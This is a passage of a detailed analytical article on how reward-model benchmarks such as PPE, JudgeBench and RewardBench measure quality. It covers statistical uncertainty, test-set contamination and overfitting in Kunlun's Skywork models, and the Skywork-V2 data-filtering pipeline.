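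A correlation of 0.77 over nine models has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is larger because the team tried 12 metrics in 12 domains and singled out the ones that worked best.

Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene models. Calculated from the scores in the table, the correlation between overall accuracy on PPE Preference and the Arena score is 0.71 across all nine models, but 0.28 without the Athene models. For PPE Correctness, it falls from 0.60 to about 0.3. Removing the two best models would lower most correlations because it narrows the range of scores, but there is still little evidence here that PPE can rank the other seven.

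Frick, Li and two of their co-authors also had a stake in the result, since they helped to make Athene and their benchmark ranks Athene-RM-70B first among reward models. That is a reason to want the experiment repeated with reward models from other developers, though not to doubt the votes, because the Arena voters couldn't see which chatbot was which.

Frick and colleagues suggest that a reward model's weakest area matters most, because training will exploit any weakness. When they weighted each model's worst prompt categories more heavily, the correlation rose to 0.80. The individual models fit this idea poorly. InternLM2-7B and Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 are almost equally accurate in their worst categories, at 60.8% and 60.7%, but their chatbots are 28 points apart. OffsetBias is less accurate than either in its worst category, at 58.6%, and its chatbot came fourth.

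### The negative correlation with RewardBench

The experiment is best known for finding that, among these nine reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse chatbots. Kunlun's Skywork-V2 paper cites this as a reason not to trust RewardBench alone, even though Kunlun's own models had led the benchmark and did badly in the experiment.

For the seven models with a known RewardBench score, the Pearson correlation between that score and the resulting chatbot's Arena score is −0.85. Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 has the highest RewardBench score of the seven, but its chatbot ranks near the bottom. The best chatbot came from InternLM2-7B, which has the lowest RewardBench score. Excluding Skywork-Gemma, whose run may have been faulty, barely changes the correlation (−0.86).

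The experiment undermines the idea that a lead of a few points at the top of RewardBench, such as Skywork's over InternLM, makes a reward model better for training. But results from nine models, or seven, can't establish that higher RewardBench scores generally go with worse training results. The Berkeley team deliberately chose popular models near the top of the leaderboard, and the seven span only about six points. Adding a few poor reward models would probably turn the correlation positive.

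The Berkeley team warns that its results, which come from DPO, may not carry over to PPO or to other starting models. In DPO the chatbot learns from answers that the starting model wrote beforehand, while in PPO it keeps writing new ones, which gives it more opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. Chatbot Arena also supplied most of the training prompts, all the votes behind PPE Preference and the final votes, and this overlap favours PPE Preference as a predictor. A company whose users ask different questions might find it a weaker predictor.

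### JudgeBench: GPT-4o's right and wrong answers

JudgeBench is closer to PPE Correctness than to the votes. Tan and colleagues argue that untrained voters can't reliably mark difficult mathematics or code and may fall back on whichever answer looks more plausible. They therefore use only questions with a known answer and collect pairs as follows:

1. Take hard questions from recent tests. The 154 knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, with 11 from each of 14 subjects. The 98 reasoning pairs and 56 mathematics pairs come from LiveBench, which draws on logic puzzles and mathematics competitions, and the 42 coding pairs come from the programming contests in LiveCodeBench.
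2. Have GPT-4o answer each question several times and mark the answers automatically.
3. Discard questions on which all the answers are right or all are wrong. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 347 survived this step.
4. Have GPT-4o mini check the marking, and remove answers that the program failed only because of their format.
5. Pair a right answer with a wrong one.

JudgeBench pairs a right and a wrong answer from GPT-4o to the same question, on the reasoning that if the model only sometimes solves a question, its wrong answers will be hard to spot. Using one model for both answers also keeps their style similar. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so favoring longer answers, which helps a lot on PPE Preference, doesn't help here.

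Tan and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them Chinese. The fifth, GRM-Gemma-2B, is a small model built on Google's Gemma.

| Reward model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
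| InternLM2-7B | 56.5 | 61.2 | 71.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 54.8 | 59.4 |

The models in the table differ by at most 17 pairs, from 208 right to 225. In coding, all four Chinese models get exactly 21 of 42 pairs right, as expected from guessing. Their identical scores are an odd coincidence, since a guessing model would get exactly 21 only about one time in eight.

On JudgeBench's 56 mathematics pairs, Skywork-Gemma gets 47 right and InternLM2-20B gets 37, a difference of only about two standard errors. On RM-Bench, InternLM2-20B was far better than Skywork-Llama at mathematics when the wrong answer had the more elaborate presentation. The answers in each JudgeBench pair look alike, so the Skywork models' bias toward elaborate presentation has little effect on their scores there.

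The JudgeBench paper concludes that reward models generally outperform prompted and fine-tuned language models as judges. Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 scores 62.3%, while the chat version of the model it was built on scores 40.9%. But the scoring rules favour reward models. A language model judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and fails if its two verdicts conflict, so random guessing would score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect its verdict and random guessing would score 50%.

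Kunlun's generative Skywork-Critic models show how large this effect is. The 8-billion-parameter critic scores 53.4% and gives contradictory verdicts on another 18.9% of pairs. Choosing between those verdicts at random would raise its score to 62.9% on average, slightly above that of the Skywork reward model of the same size.

JudgeBench also partly tests whether a judge can solve the problems itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 64.6% of the questions and judges 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4o is similar, solving 54.6% and judging 56.6% correctly. Judges that reason at length do much better, with o3-mini reaching 80.9% at its highest setting. An ordinary reward model scores responses without writing out any reasoning, which may be why these five models cluster not far above chance.

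### How little a JudgeBench rank means

Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 is second among Kunlun's 24 models on JudgeBench, with 66.5. On 350 pairs the standard error of that score is 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times as much:

66.5 ± 1.96 × 2.5 = 66.5 ± 4.9.

The interval runs from 61.6 to 71.4, which covers every score from first place (70.2) to eighteenth (62.0). The same model could have scored anywhere in that range on a different set of 350 questions.

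That interval is slightly too narrow because Kunlun averages the four categories equally, so one coding pair moves the score by 0.6 of a point and one knowledge pair by only 0.16. Giving the 42 coding pairs this much weight widens the interval to about 5.4 points either way. Different results on four coding pairs would be enough to account for the 2.3-point gap between Kunlun's score for InternLM2-20B and the one published with JudgeBench.

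Tan and colleagues checked whether their sample was large enough by expanding the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. Six general-purpose language models ranked in the same order on the larger set. But their scores on the original pairs ranged from 35% to 62%, so most of them were easy to tell apart, and three of the scores moved by more than four points on the larger set. Shifts of that size would reorder a group of seventeen reward models that lie within 4.5 points of each other.

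### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Comparing two models by the interval around each score is imprecise, because both judge the same 350 pairs. The difference between their scores depends only on the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, not on pairs so easy that both get them right or so hard that both get them wrong.

Call the number that only model A gets right b, and the number that only model B gets right c. With n pairs in total, A's lead is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

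√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 gets 225 pairs right and InternLM2-7B gets 208, so b − c is 17 and Skywork leads by 4.9 points. The totals don't show how often the two models disagree, so the table covers three possibilities, starting with the number of disagreements expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

| Pairs on which they disagree | Only Skywork right | Only InternLM right | 95% interval for Skywork's lead |
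|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 91 | 74 | −2.3 to 12.0 |
| 95 | 56 | 39 | −0.6 to 10.3 |
| 47 | 32 | 15 | 1.1 to 8.7 |

The same lead of 17 pairs is compatible with chance in the first two rows but not in the third, because a lead that size is only significant when the models disagree on fewer than about 75 pairs. Two reward models with similar training data will usually fail on many of the same questions, so a paired test might well separate some models whose individual confidence intervals overlap.

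The smallest differences could easily be due to chance. Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 leads InternLM2-20B by three pairs. Even if those were the only pairs the two models disagreed on, which is the best case for Skywork, one of two equally good models would win all three one time in four.

### The smaller error on PPE Preference

PPE Preference has far more data than JudgeBench, but its accuracy scores exclude ties, so not all of its 16,038 votes count. The published accuracies for the 568 German prompts are consistent with 350 decided votes. At a similar rate, about 10,000 votes would count overall. Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2, which scores 63.6, would then have a standard error of just under 0.5 points and a 95% interval from about 62.7 to 64.5, which covers roughly the first six places among the 24 models. JudgeBench would need about 9,600 pairs, 27 times as many as it has, to be as precise.

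PPE Correctness is nearly as precise. It has 12,775 pairs, but each question supplies five of them, so they are not independent. The standard error is between 0.4 and 1.0 points, depending on how similar the five results for each question tend to be.

Sun and colleagues lost this advantage by drawing at most 512 items from each part of a benchmark to save computing time, which widens the interval on PPE Preference to about four points either way. Their judge, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, scores 64.3 there, and a rival built on the same model scores 65.2, a gap far too small to rank them.

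With 10,000 votes, sampling is no longer the largest source of error. Kunlun and the Berkeley team tested Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.1 on the same votes, and their results differ by 3.7 points, about four times the sampling margin of error. The model ranks seventeenth of the 24 on Kunlun's figure and would rank close to last on Berkeley's.

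## How a reward model comes to fit one benchmark

A reward model fits a benchmark when it gains score there without a matching gain on other tests of the same ability. Kunlun's first-generation models led the original RewardBench and then scattered across the later tests, so they are natural suspects. Fitting can happen in four ways, and each leaves different evidence:

- Leaked test items. The training data contains prompts or answers from the benchmark. A search for shared wording finds them, and the score should fall when the developer removes them and retrains.
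- Similar training data. The training pairs resemble the test pairs without copying them. A search finds nothing, but swapping in another dataset on the same backbone changes the score on this benchmark far more than on others.
- Selection by score. The developer tries many designs and keeps the one that scores highest. Part of its lead is luck, which disappears on new questions of the same kind.
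- Shared parentage. Many leaderboard entries descend from one model or dataset. No single model gains points this way, but the top of the table fills with models that make the same mistakes and move together on a new test.

### The overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench

Kunlun released the 80,000 preference pairs behind its first models in September 2024. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 reported in a GitHub post, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, that some of their prompts also appear in RewardBench. His script cuts every prompt in both collections into sequences of 7 to 13 words and flags any two prompts that share a sequence. One flagged prompt is an instruction to act as a novelist and invent captivating stories.

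The script flagged 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark, but they are spread very unevenly:

| RewardBench group | Prompts | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 37 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 41 | 9% |
| Safety | 740 | 65 | 9% |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 447 | 233 | 52% |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | 297 | 30% |

The count of 297 code matches exaggerates the problem. RewardBench contains the same 164 programming tasks in six languages, and each language has about 50 matches, so nearly all the matches probably come from the same 50 or so tasks.

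The overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a public dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. In the Magpie method, a chat model receives an empty conversation template and writes the user's question itself. Lambert would not have expected such data to contain test items, and he suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of RewardBench's prompts. Other RewardBench prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. Neither explanation requires that Kunlun intended the overlap.

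The script compared only prompts. ArmoRM, an older reward model, had selected the better and worse answers in the Magpie data, and these were not the answers RewardBench uses. Training on a flagged pair therefore exposed a reward model to the question but probably not to the two answers it would later rank. The model could still have learned something useful, such as the correct result of a math problem.

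Kunlun removed the flagged pairs that came from Magpie Ultra and called the result v0.2. According to Liu and colleagues, this cut the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell much less, from 673 to 460, because other parts of the dataset still overlapped with them. Kunlun then retrained both models with the same settings:

| Model | Data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Total |
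|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | v0.1 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | v0.2 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 94.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | v0.1 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | v0.2 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 93.1 |

Both models' totals rose slightly, as did their scores on Reasoning, the group with by far the most overlap. The gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points are within sampling error, so the safer conclusion is that the clean-up made no measurable difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the overlap improved the models, perhaps because the removed pairs reflected different preferences from RewardBench's. Kunlun also trained on a version with every match removed and reports almost identical results, but doesn't give the scores.

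Another of Kunlun's experiments supports the same conclusion. Preference 700K, a widely used public mixture, overlaps with even more of the benchmark's prompts (800). Kunlun trained the same two backbones on it, and they scored 86.9 and 88.1, more than five points below the models trained on v0.1.

The overlap in Chat Hard was also too small to explain Skywork's lead there. The 27-billion-parameter model led its nearest rival, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B, by 4.3 points in that category, where 41 prompts matched. A model with Nemotron's accuracy of 87.1% would get about 36 of those right, and getting the other five right would add only 1.2 points.

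### Leaks that a word search misses

A search for shared sequences cannot find a paraphrased question. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025), who works on competing preference datasets at Nvidia, tried a different check on JudgeBench. The benchmark's 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times so that a program can find it. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. The correct answers stayed correct, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that a model had learned the template.

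Skywork-Llama-8B v0.1 fell from 58.5% to 53.0%, and v0.2 from 59.7% to 53.9%, a difference of eight or nine questions each. Kunlun released v0.1 before JudgeBench appeared, so the edit probably lowers the score of a model that never saw the benchmark by about five points. Only a larger drop would be a reason to suspect a leak.

A reward model's backbone can also have been trained on test items before the developer adds any preference data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked language models on 20 benchmarks and found that some public base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. The study concerns language models, but a reward model built on such a backbone could recognise the right answer from memory,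 even if its developer had removed all test items from the preference data.

### Training data that resembles the test

Kunlun's 80,000 pairs cover mostly the same skills as RewardBench. Half of the roughly 60,000 Magpie pairs are mathematics and another 14% are programming. About 6,700 pairs from WildGuardMix contrast refusals with harmful answers, or helpful answers with needless refusals. Another 8,500 come from OffsetBias, in which the rejected answer looks well made but contains a specific error, much as in Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues say they chose the mixture for abilities that matter in training chatbots, and most developers would include mathematics, code and safety anyway.

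Nearly all of the difference in overall score between the two datasets came from one group, Chat Hard. Replacing Preference 700K with Kunlun's selection raised the Chat Hard score from 67.3 to 87.3 on the Llama backbone and from 71.7 to 91.4 on Gemma. The four groups count equally, so those 20 points add about five to the overall score.

Part of that gain may come from peculiarities of the benchmark. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some Chat Hard prompts. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements, and GPT-4 also labelled the OffsetBias pairs in Kunlun's data. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer puts its result in a box, while the wrong one writes it after a heading. A reward model could learn to prefer the box without checking the mathematics. These researchers work at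 Nvidia and were introducing a rival dataset, but anyone can inspect the patterns they describe.

Some earlier models had a similar advantage on the fifth group of the 2024 RewardBench, which consisted of older test sets. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that models trained on Nvidia's data did well on the other groups but trailed on this one, probably because their rivals had trained on the training portions of the same datasets. Some benchmark makers now try to prevent this advantage. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces a benchmark whose leaderboard excludes reward models known to have trained on data similar to its test sets.

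### One backbone, two datasets

The best test of similarity changes only the training data. Malik and colleagues at Ai2 report full results for 17 reward models, including four that started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and used the same learning rate and one pass through the data. They trained one of the four only on Skywork's data, two only on Ai2's Tulu data, and one on both datasets.

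| Test | Tulu data, mean of two | Skywork data | Both | Skywork minus Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 85.9 | +8.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 59.5 | 65.8 | 68.0 | +6.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.8 | 59.5 | 60.8 | −0.3 |
| RM-Bench | 67.1 | 66.1 | 68.4 | −1.0 |
| PPE Preference | 63.5 | 61.0 | 62.9 | −2.5 |
| Best-of-16 selection | 53.3 | 49.2 | 53.8 | −4.1 |

Skywork's data produced large gains on Ai2's two benchmarks but none on the three tests from other groups, and it made best-of-16 selection worse. This is close to the pattern that fitting a benchmark would produce. Kunlun did not take part in the experiment.

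The comparison uses a single Skywork run, so only the large differences mean much. Even the two Tulu models, which have identical listed settings, differ by 2.0 points on PPE Correctness and 1.1 on RewardBench 2, although by only 0.1 on the original RewardBench. A second Skywork model, trained with two passes through the data, performed similarly, scoring 88.3 on the original RewardBench and again picking poorly in best-of-16 selection. One pass through Tulu's roughly 270,000 pairs is also more than three times as much training as one pass through Skywork's 80,000.

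More training on the Tulu data also narrows the gap. After two passes, the model trained on it scores 63.5 on RewardBench 2, about three points below the 66.7 of the model trained on Skywork's data.

Malik and colleagues list the best RewardBench 2 result for each training dataset on five backbones of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models trained on Skywork's data score highest on all five, but only by 0.8 to 4.0 points.

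| Domain of RewardBench 2 | Skywork minus Tulu, mean of five backbones | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | +15.3 | +7.4 to +22.4 |
| Safety | +6.8 | +5.2 to +9.1 |
| Ties | +2.3 | −6.4 to +7.8 |
| Precise instruction following | +1.0 | −6.9 to +6.3 |
| Math | −0.2 | −5.5 to +7.1 |
| Factuality | −10.9 | −12.9 to −8.5 |

Focus, Safety and Factuality each change in the same direction on every backbone, which is much stronger evidence than the single run. Focus, Safety and Math continue groups from the original RewardBench, though on Math the two datasets do about equally well on average. Factuality is new and best predicts success in best-of-16 selection, so the loss there is consistent with the poorer selections.

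Wang and colleagues at Nvidia made a similar comparison. Their starting model scored 73.6 on RM-Bench and 64.9 on JudgeBench when trained on Skywork's data, and 77.3 and 68.6 when trained on Nvidia's own HelpSteer2-Preference, which has about 7,000 human-labelled pairs. Nvidia had an interest in its own data doing better, but the result agrees with Ai2's finding that Skywork's data had no advantage on tests from outside Ai2.

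### Choosing designs by their score

A developer can fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, by testing on it repeatedly and using the results to choose settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, calls this adaptive overfitting.

Kunlun used RewardBench scores to compare three data mixtures and eight loss functions, though an internal validation set guided its choice of safety data. Nvidia also used RewardBench to choose between designs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ranked 14 designs on the benchmark, and the winner became the model that overtook Skywork's in October 2024. They argued that the benchmark's many subcategories made overfitting to particular tasks unlikely. Since both companies chose designs this way, the practice is no special reason to doubt the Chinese models.

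The part of a lead that is due to luck can be estimated. Suppose a developer tests k equally good designs, and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The highest score will on average exceed the true accuracy by

s × c(k),

where c(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.42 for eight designs, 1.70 for 14 and 2.51 for 100. With a standard error of 0.5 points on the original RewardBench, the winner's score would be too high by 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 points. In practice the errors are not independent, because all the designs face the same questions, and the excess is smaller.

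Luck of this size could decide first place, where leads were often below one point, but it could not produce Skywork's four-point lead over InternLM2-20B. The calculation covers only random error. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score can also give the model real but narrow advantages, such as a preference for boxed results, and together these can raise the score by much more than luck does.

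After releasing its first models, Kunlun inspected the data by hand, filtered it with several language models and retrained on 66,000 pairs. The new models scored 96.3 and 94.9. Adding 20,000 pairs from the Magpie data it had earlier discarded raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5, three points above the released versions. Liu and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or a better reward signal, and Kunlun held the models back for further testing.

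### Many entries from one parent

Kunlun released its data as well as its models, and other developers built on both. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench were derived from Kunlun's models or data. In the Skywork-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

When 16 of 20 entries are close relatives, the 20 provide little more independent evidence than five unrelated entries would. If the shared data suits RewardBench unusually well, all 16 score higher, and their high rankings look like repeated confirmation of a good method. The overlap in v0.1 spread in the same way, so Ai2 added a leaderboard warning to every model known to have trained on that dataset.

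A large family also gives chance more opportunities. Each new variant is another draw, and the leaderboard shows the lucky ones first. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which modifies the loss function, scores 95.0 on the original RewardBench, 0.7 points above Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2. On the six other benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' table it gains on two and loses on four:

| Benchmark | Skywork-Gemma-27B v0.2 | LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Difference |
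|---|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench | 94.3 | 95.0 | +0.7 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 71.0 | +3.4 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.9 | 63.9 | +2.0 |
| PPE Preference | 63.6 | 62.4 | −1.2 |
| RMB | 69.4 | 67.9 | −1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 64.2 | −2.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 72.5 | −2.8 |

The variant is better at some things and worse at others, and its higher place on the old leaderboard does not make it a better reward model overall.

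### "Metric capture" and the correlation of 0.97

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for Ai2's own. They took this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had raised their models' scores on the first version more than they had improved the models themselves.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Scores on the two versions have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 across the 17 Ai2 models with full results, including three that Ai2 deliberately spoiled. Other developers do not publish such models, so their scores cover a much narrower range, which lowers the correlation even when nobody has tuned a model to the benchmark.

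A correlation measures how large the scatter around a line is compared with the spread along it. If the spread grows by a factor u while the line and the scatter stay the same, a correlation r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Ai2's scores on the original RewardBench have a standard deviation of 5.0 points among the 14 usable models and 16.7 among all 17, including the spoiled ones. The ratio of the two, u, is about 3.36. The correlation with RM-Bench is 0.69 among the usable models, and the formula gives 0.95 when adjusted for the wider range of scores. Ai2 reports 0.98 for all 17, so the wider range explains nearly all of the increase.

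For PPE Preference, the formula predicts a rise from 0.26 to only 0.67, but the reported value is 0.94. The three spoiled models not only widen the range but also create a relation that barely exists among the usable models, because the worst of them agrees with just 36% of human votes.

The middle column below shows results recalculated from Ai2's scores. The last column also leaves out the two models that Ai2 trained only on Skywork's data.

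| Pearson correlation of the original RewardBench with | All 17 | Without the 3 spoiled models | Also without the 2 Skywork-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| PPE Preference | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The last column is better evidence for metric capture than Malik and colleagues' comparison. The original RewardBench predicts RM-Bench and PPE Correctness scores well for the 12 models other than the two Skywork-only ones. Those two score 87 or 88 on the original RewardBench but do no better on the other tests than models that score about 78 on it. Removing them barely changes the spread of original RewardBench scores, so range cannot explain why the prediction improves this time.

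Twelve models is a small sample, though, and removing the most unusual points from a small sample raises its correlation. The three models with a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone also make up most of the top of the range. Five of the 12 were trained on Skywork's data combined with Tulu's and follow the general pattern, so only Skywork's data used alone seems to cause the mismatch.

### Thin data or a chase after the leaderboard

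This doesn't prove that Kunlun tuned its models to RewardBench. In the Skywork-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues blame the public preference data of the time, which they describe as narrow, often labelled by machines and poorly checked. A reward model trained on such data would do well on the abilities the data covers and badly on the rest, whatever its developer intended.

Ai2's combined model, trained on Skywork's data plus Tulu's, kept most of the high score on the original RewardBench, had the best score of the four models on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and recovered the whole loss in best-of-16 selection. Skywork's pairs therefore did no harm in themselves, but they lacked something that Tulu's supplied, most visibly practice in spotting factual errors. On all five smaller backbones, combining the datasets gave a higher average on RewardBench 2 than using either one alone.

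The benchmarks also test different abilities. Recognising an off-topic answer should not help a model predict which of two chatbots a visitor will vote for. Strictly speaking, a model has fitted a benchmark only if its gain there fails to carry over to another test of the same ability. Skywork's greatest strength does carry over, since its data raises scores on Chat Hard in the original RewardBench and on Focus in RewardBench 2, which uses new prompts written by people.

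But Focus is only a partly independent check, because Ai2 built its wrong answers with the method used in LLMBar, the source of most Chat Hard pairs. A model could score higher on both by learning to recognize answers made that way, without learning to notice in general when an answer misses the question. Testing it on off-topic answers produced differently, such as ones chatbots gave by accident, could show which it had learned.

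Zhilin Wang is less charitable. He writes that intent is hard to pin down, but argues that the episode shows Kunlun's team knows how to select public data that produces high scores on a popular benchmark. That fairly describes the 80,000 pairs, but it would also be true of a team that selected good data and happened to measure it with RewardBench. Outsiders could examine the question only because Kunlun had published the data, which it did not do for its second generation of reward models.

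## Skywork-V2 and its lead on every benchmark

Kunlun trained its second-generation reward models, Skywork-V2, with the same Bradley-Terry method as the first, but on 26 million preference pairs instead of about 80,000. Liu and colleagues posted their paper on 2 July 2025 and revised it the next day. A longer version followed in March 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICLR lists the work as a poster under another title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. In Kunlun's tests, the main release, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 (V2-Llama-8B below), beats every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks.

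### Filtering 40 million pairs down to 26 million

Kunlun collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. Language models wrote the prompts or answers in over 99% of the pairs. About 40% of the prompts ask for information, 33% concern code, and only 4% ask for creative writing. More than 95% of the pairs are in English.

The first stage covers fewer than a million pairs and runs for eight rounds:

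1. Language models describe each pair. They name the type of task, judge how objective and how controversial the choice is, and write a short guideline for deciding it.
2. Human annotators label some of the pairs, starting from the first-generation v0.2 data. They may use search engines and chatbots but must make the final decision themselves. The results are the "gold" pairs.
3. Kunlun trains a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models have labelled, and keeps the checkpoint that is most accurate on the gold pairs.
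4. A search collects new pairs that resemble the ones this model got wrong or was unsure about.
5. Several language models label the new pairs by majority vote, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. These become silver pairs for the next round.

The number of similar pairs the search in step 4 collects depends on p, the probability the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. If p is 0.5 or less, the search collects eight pairs. Otherwise it collects 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.95.

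Fewer than 20 human annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the final 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues put the human share at "a couple percent", which is hard to reconcile with their weekly figures.

The second stage processes the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. Language models relabel a pair only if the best reward model from the first stage disagrees with its original label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provides another filter. A pair passes if its original label agrees with this model and with either the best reward model or the language models. The pipeline discarded about 14 million pairs. For an experimental variant, V2-Llama-8B-40M, Kunlun swapped the chosen and rejected answers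 in the discarded pairs and added them back to the training data.

### Which steps raised the scores

Kunlun tested the steps on an early collection of 16 million pairs. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score after training on each version of the data.

| Training data | Seed data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
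| The same, with discarded pairs reversed and added | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with discarded pairs reversed and added | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, human guidance had added 4.8 points. Reversing the labels on the discarded pairs added 4.0 points when people had guided the filter, but only 0.3 when they had not. A separate check helps explain the difference, because reversing a correctly labeled pair turns a good example into a bad one. People agreed with 92% of the reversals chosen by the two reward models from Kunlun's first stage, but with only 60% of those chosen by a pair of first-generation Skywork models.

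In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by just 0.1, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding similar gold pairs to the language models' prompts raised it by another 0.9.

The gain from human annotation depended heavily on what the annotators could consult. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With written descriptions of each pair, they raised it to 72.1, and with search engines and chatbots, to 74.2. Scores for the three groups of pairs in this experiment differed by up to 0.6 points before any relabelling, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators may be noise.

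Adding more preference data did little by itself to improve scores. Kunlun also trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all 39 combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 over the seven benchmarks, slightly below the best single-dataset model's 69.4. By contrast, about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM.

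### Scores against earlier reward models and generative judges

Generative reward models had become the main rivals by mid-2025. J1 and RM-R1 are language models trained to reason before they give a verdict. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each question and then applies them. A second model, MetaRM, helps combine several attempts. LMUnit, from the American company Contextual AI, breaks the judgement into small tests written in ordinary language. In the table, a dash means Kunlun lists no score.

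| Model | Original RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Llama-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B | – | 82.1 | – | – | – | – |
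| J1-Llama-70B | 93.3 | – | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B (DeepSeek version) | 90.9 | – | – | – | 83.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B with MetaRM | 90.4 | – | 67.2 | 63.2 | – | – |
| o3-mini (high) | – | – | – | – | – | 86.2 |

V2-Llama-8B scores higher than the listed reward models in every column. It leads by nine to eleven points on PPE and RM-Bench, which is many times the sampling error. Even the smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats INF-ORM on both halves of PPE.

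Other researchers have confirmed that small generative judges are weak on these tests. Sun and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of RM-R1 scores 65.2 on PPE Preference and 62.0 on PPE Correctness. Yue and colleagues found that RRM-32B, which also reasons before giving its verdict, scores 60.2 on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain. V2-Qwen3-0.6B averages 66.7 on the same five domains, although it scores answers one at a time, while RRM-32B has to choose from a list.

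On RewardBench 2, V2-Llama-8B leads LMUnit by only 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. The lead comes almost entirely from Precise instruction following, where V2-Llama-8B scores 66.3 and LMUnit 54.4. Across the other five domains, they average 87.7 and 87.6. V2-Llama-8B has a ninth of LMUnit's parameters and generates no text, so it takes far less compute to run.

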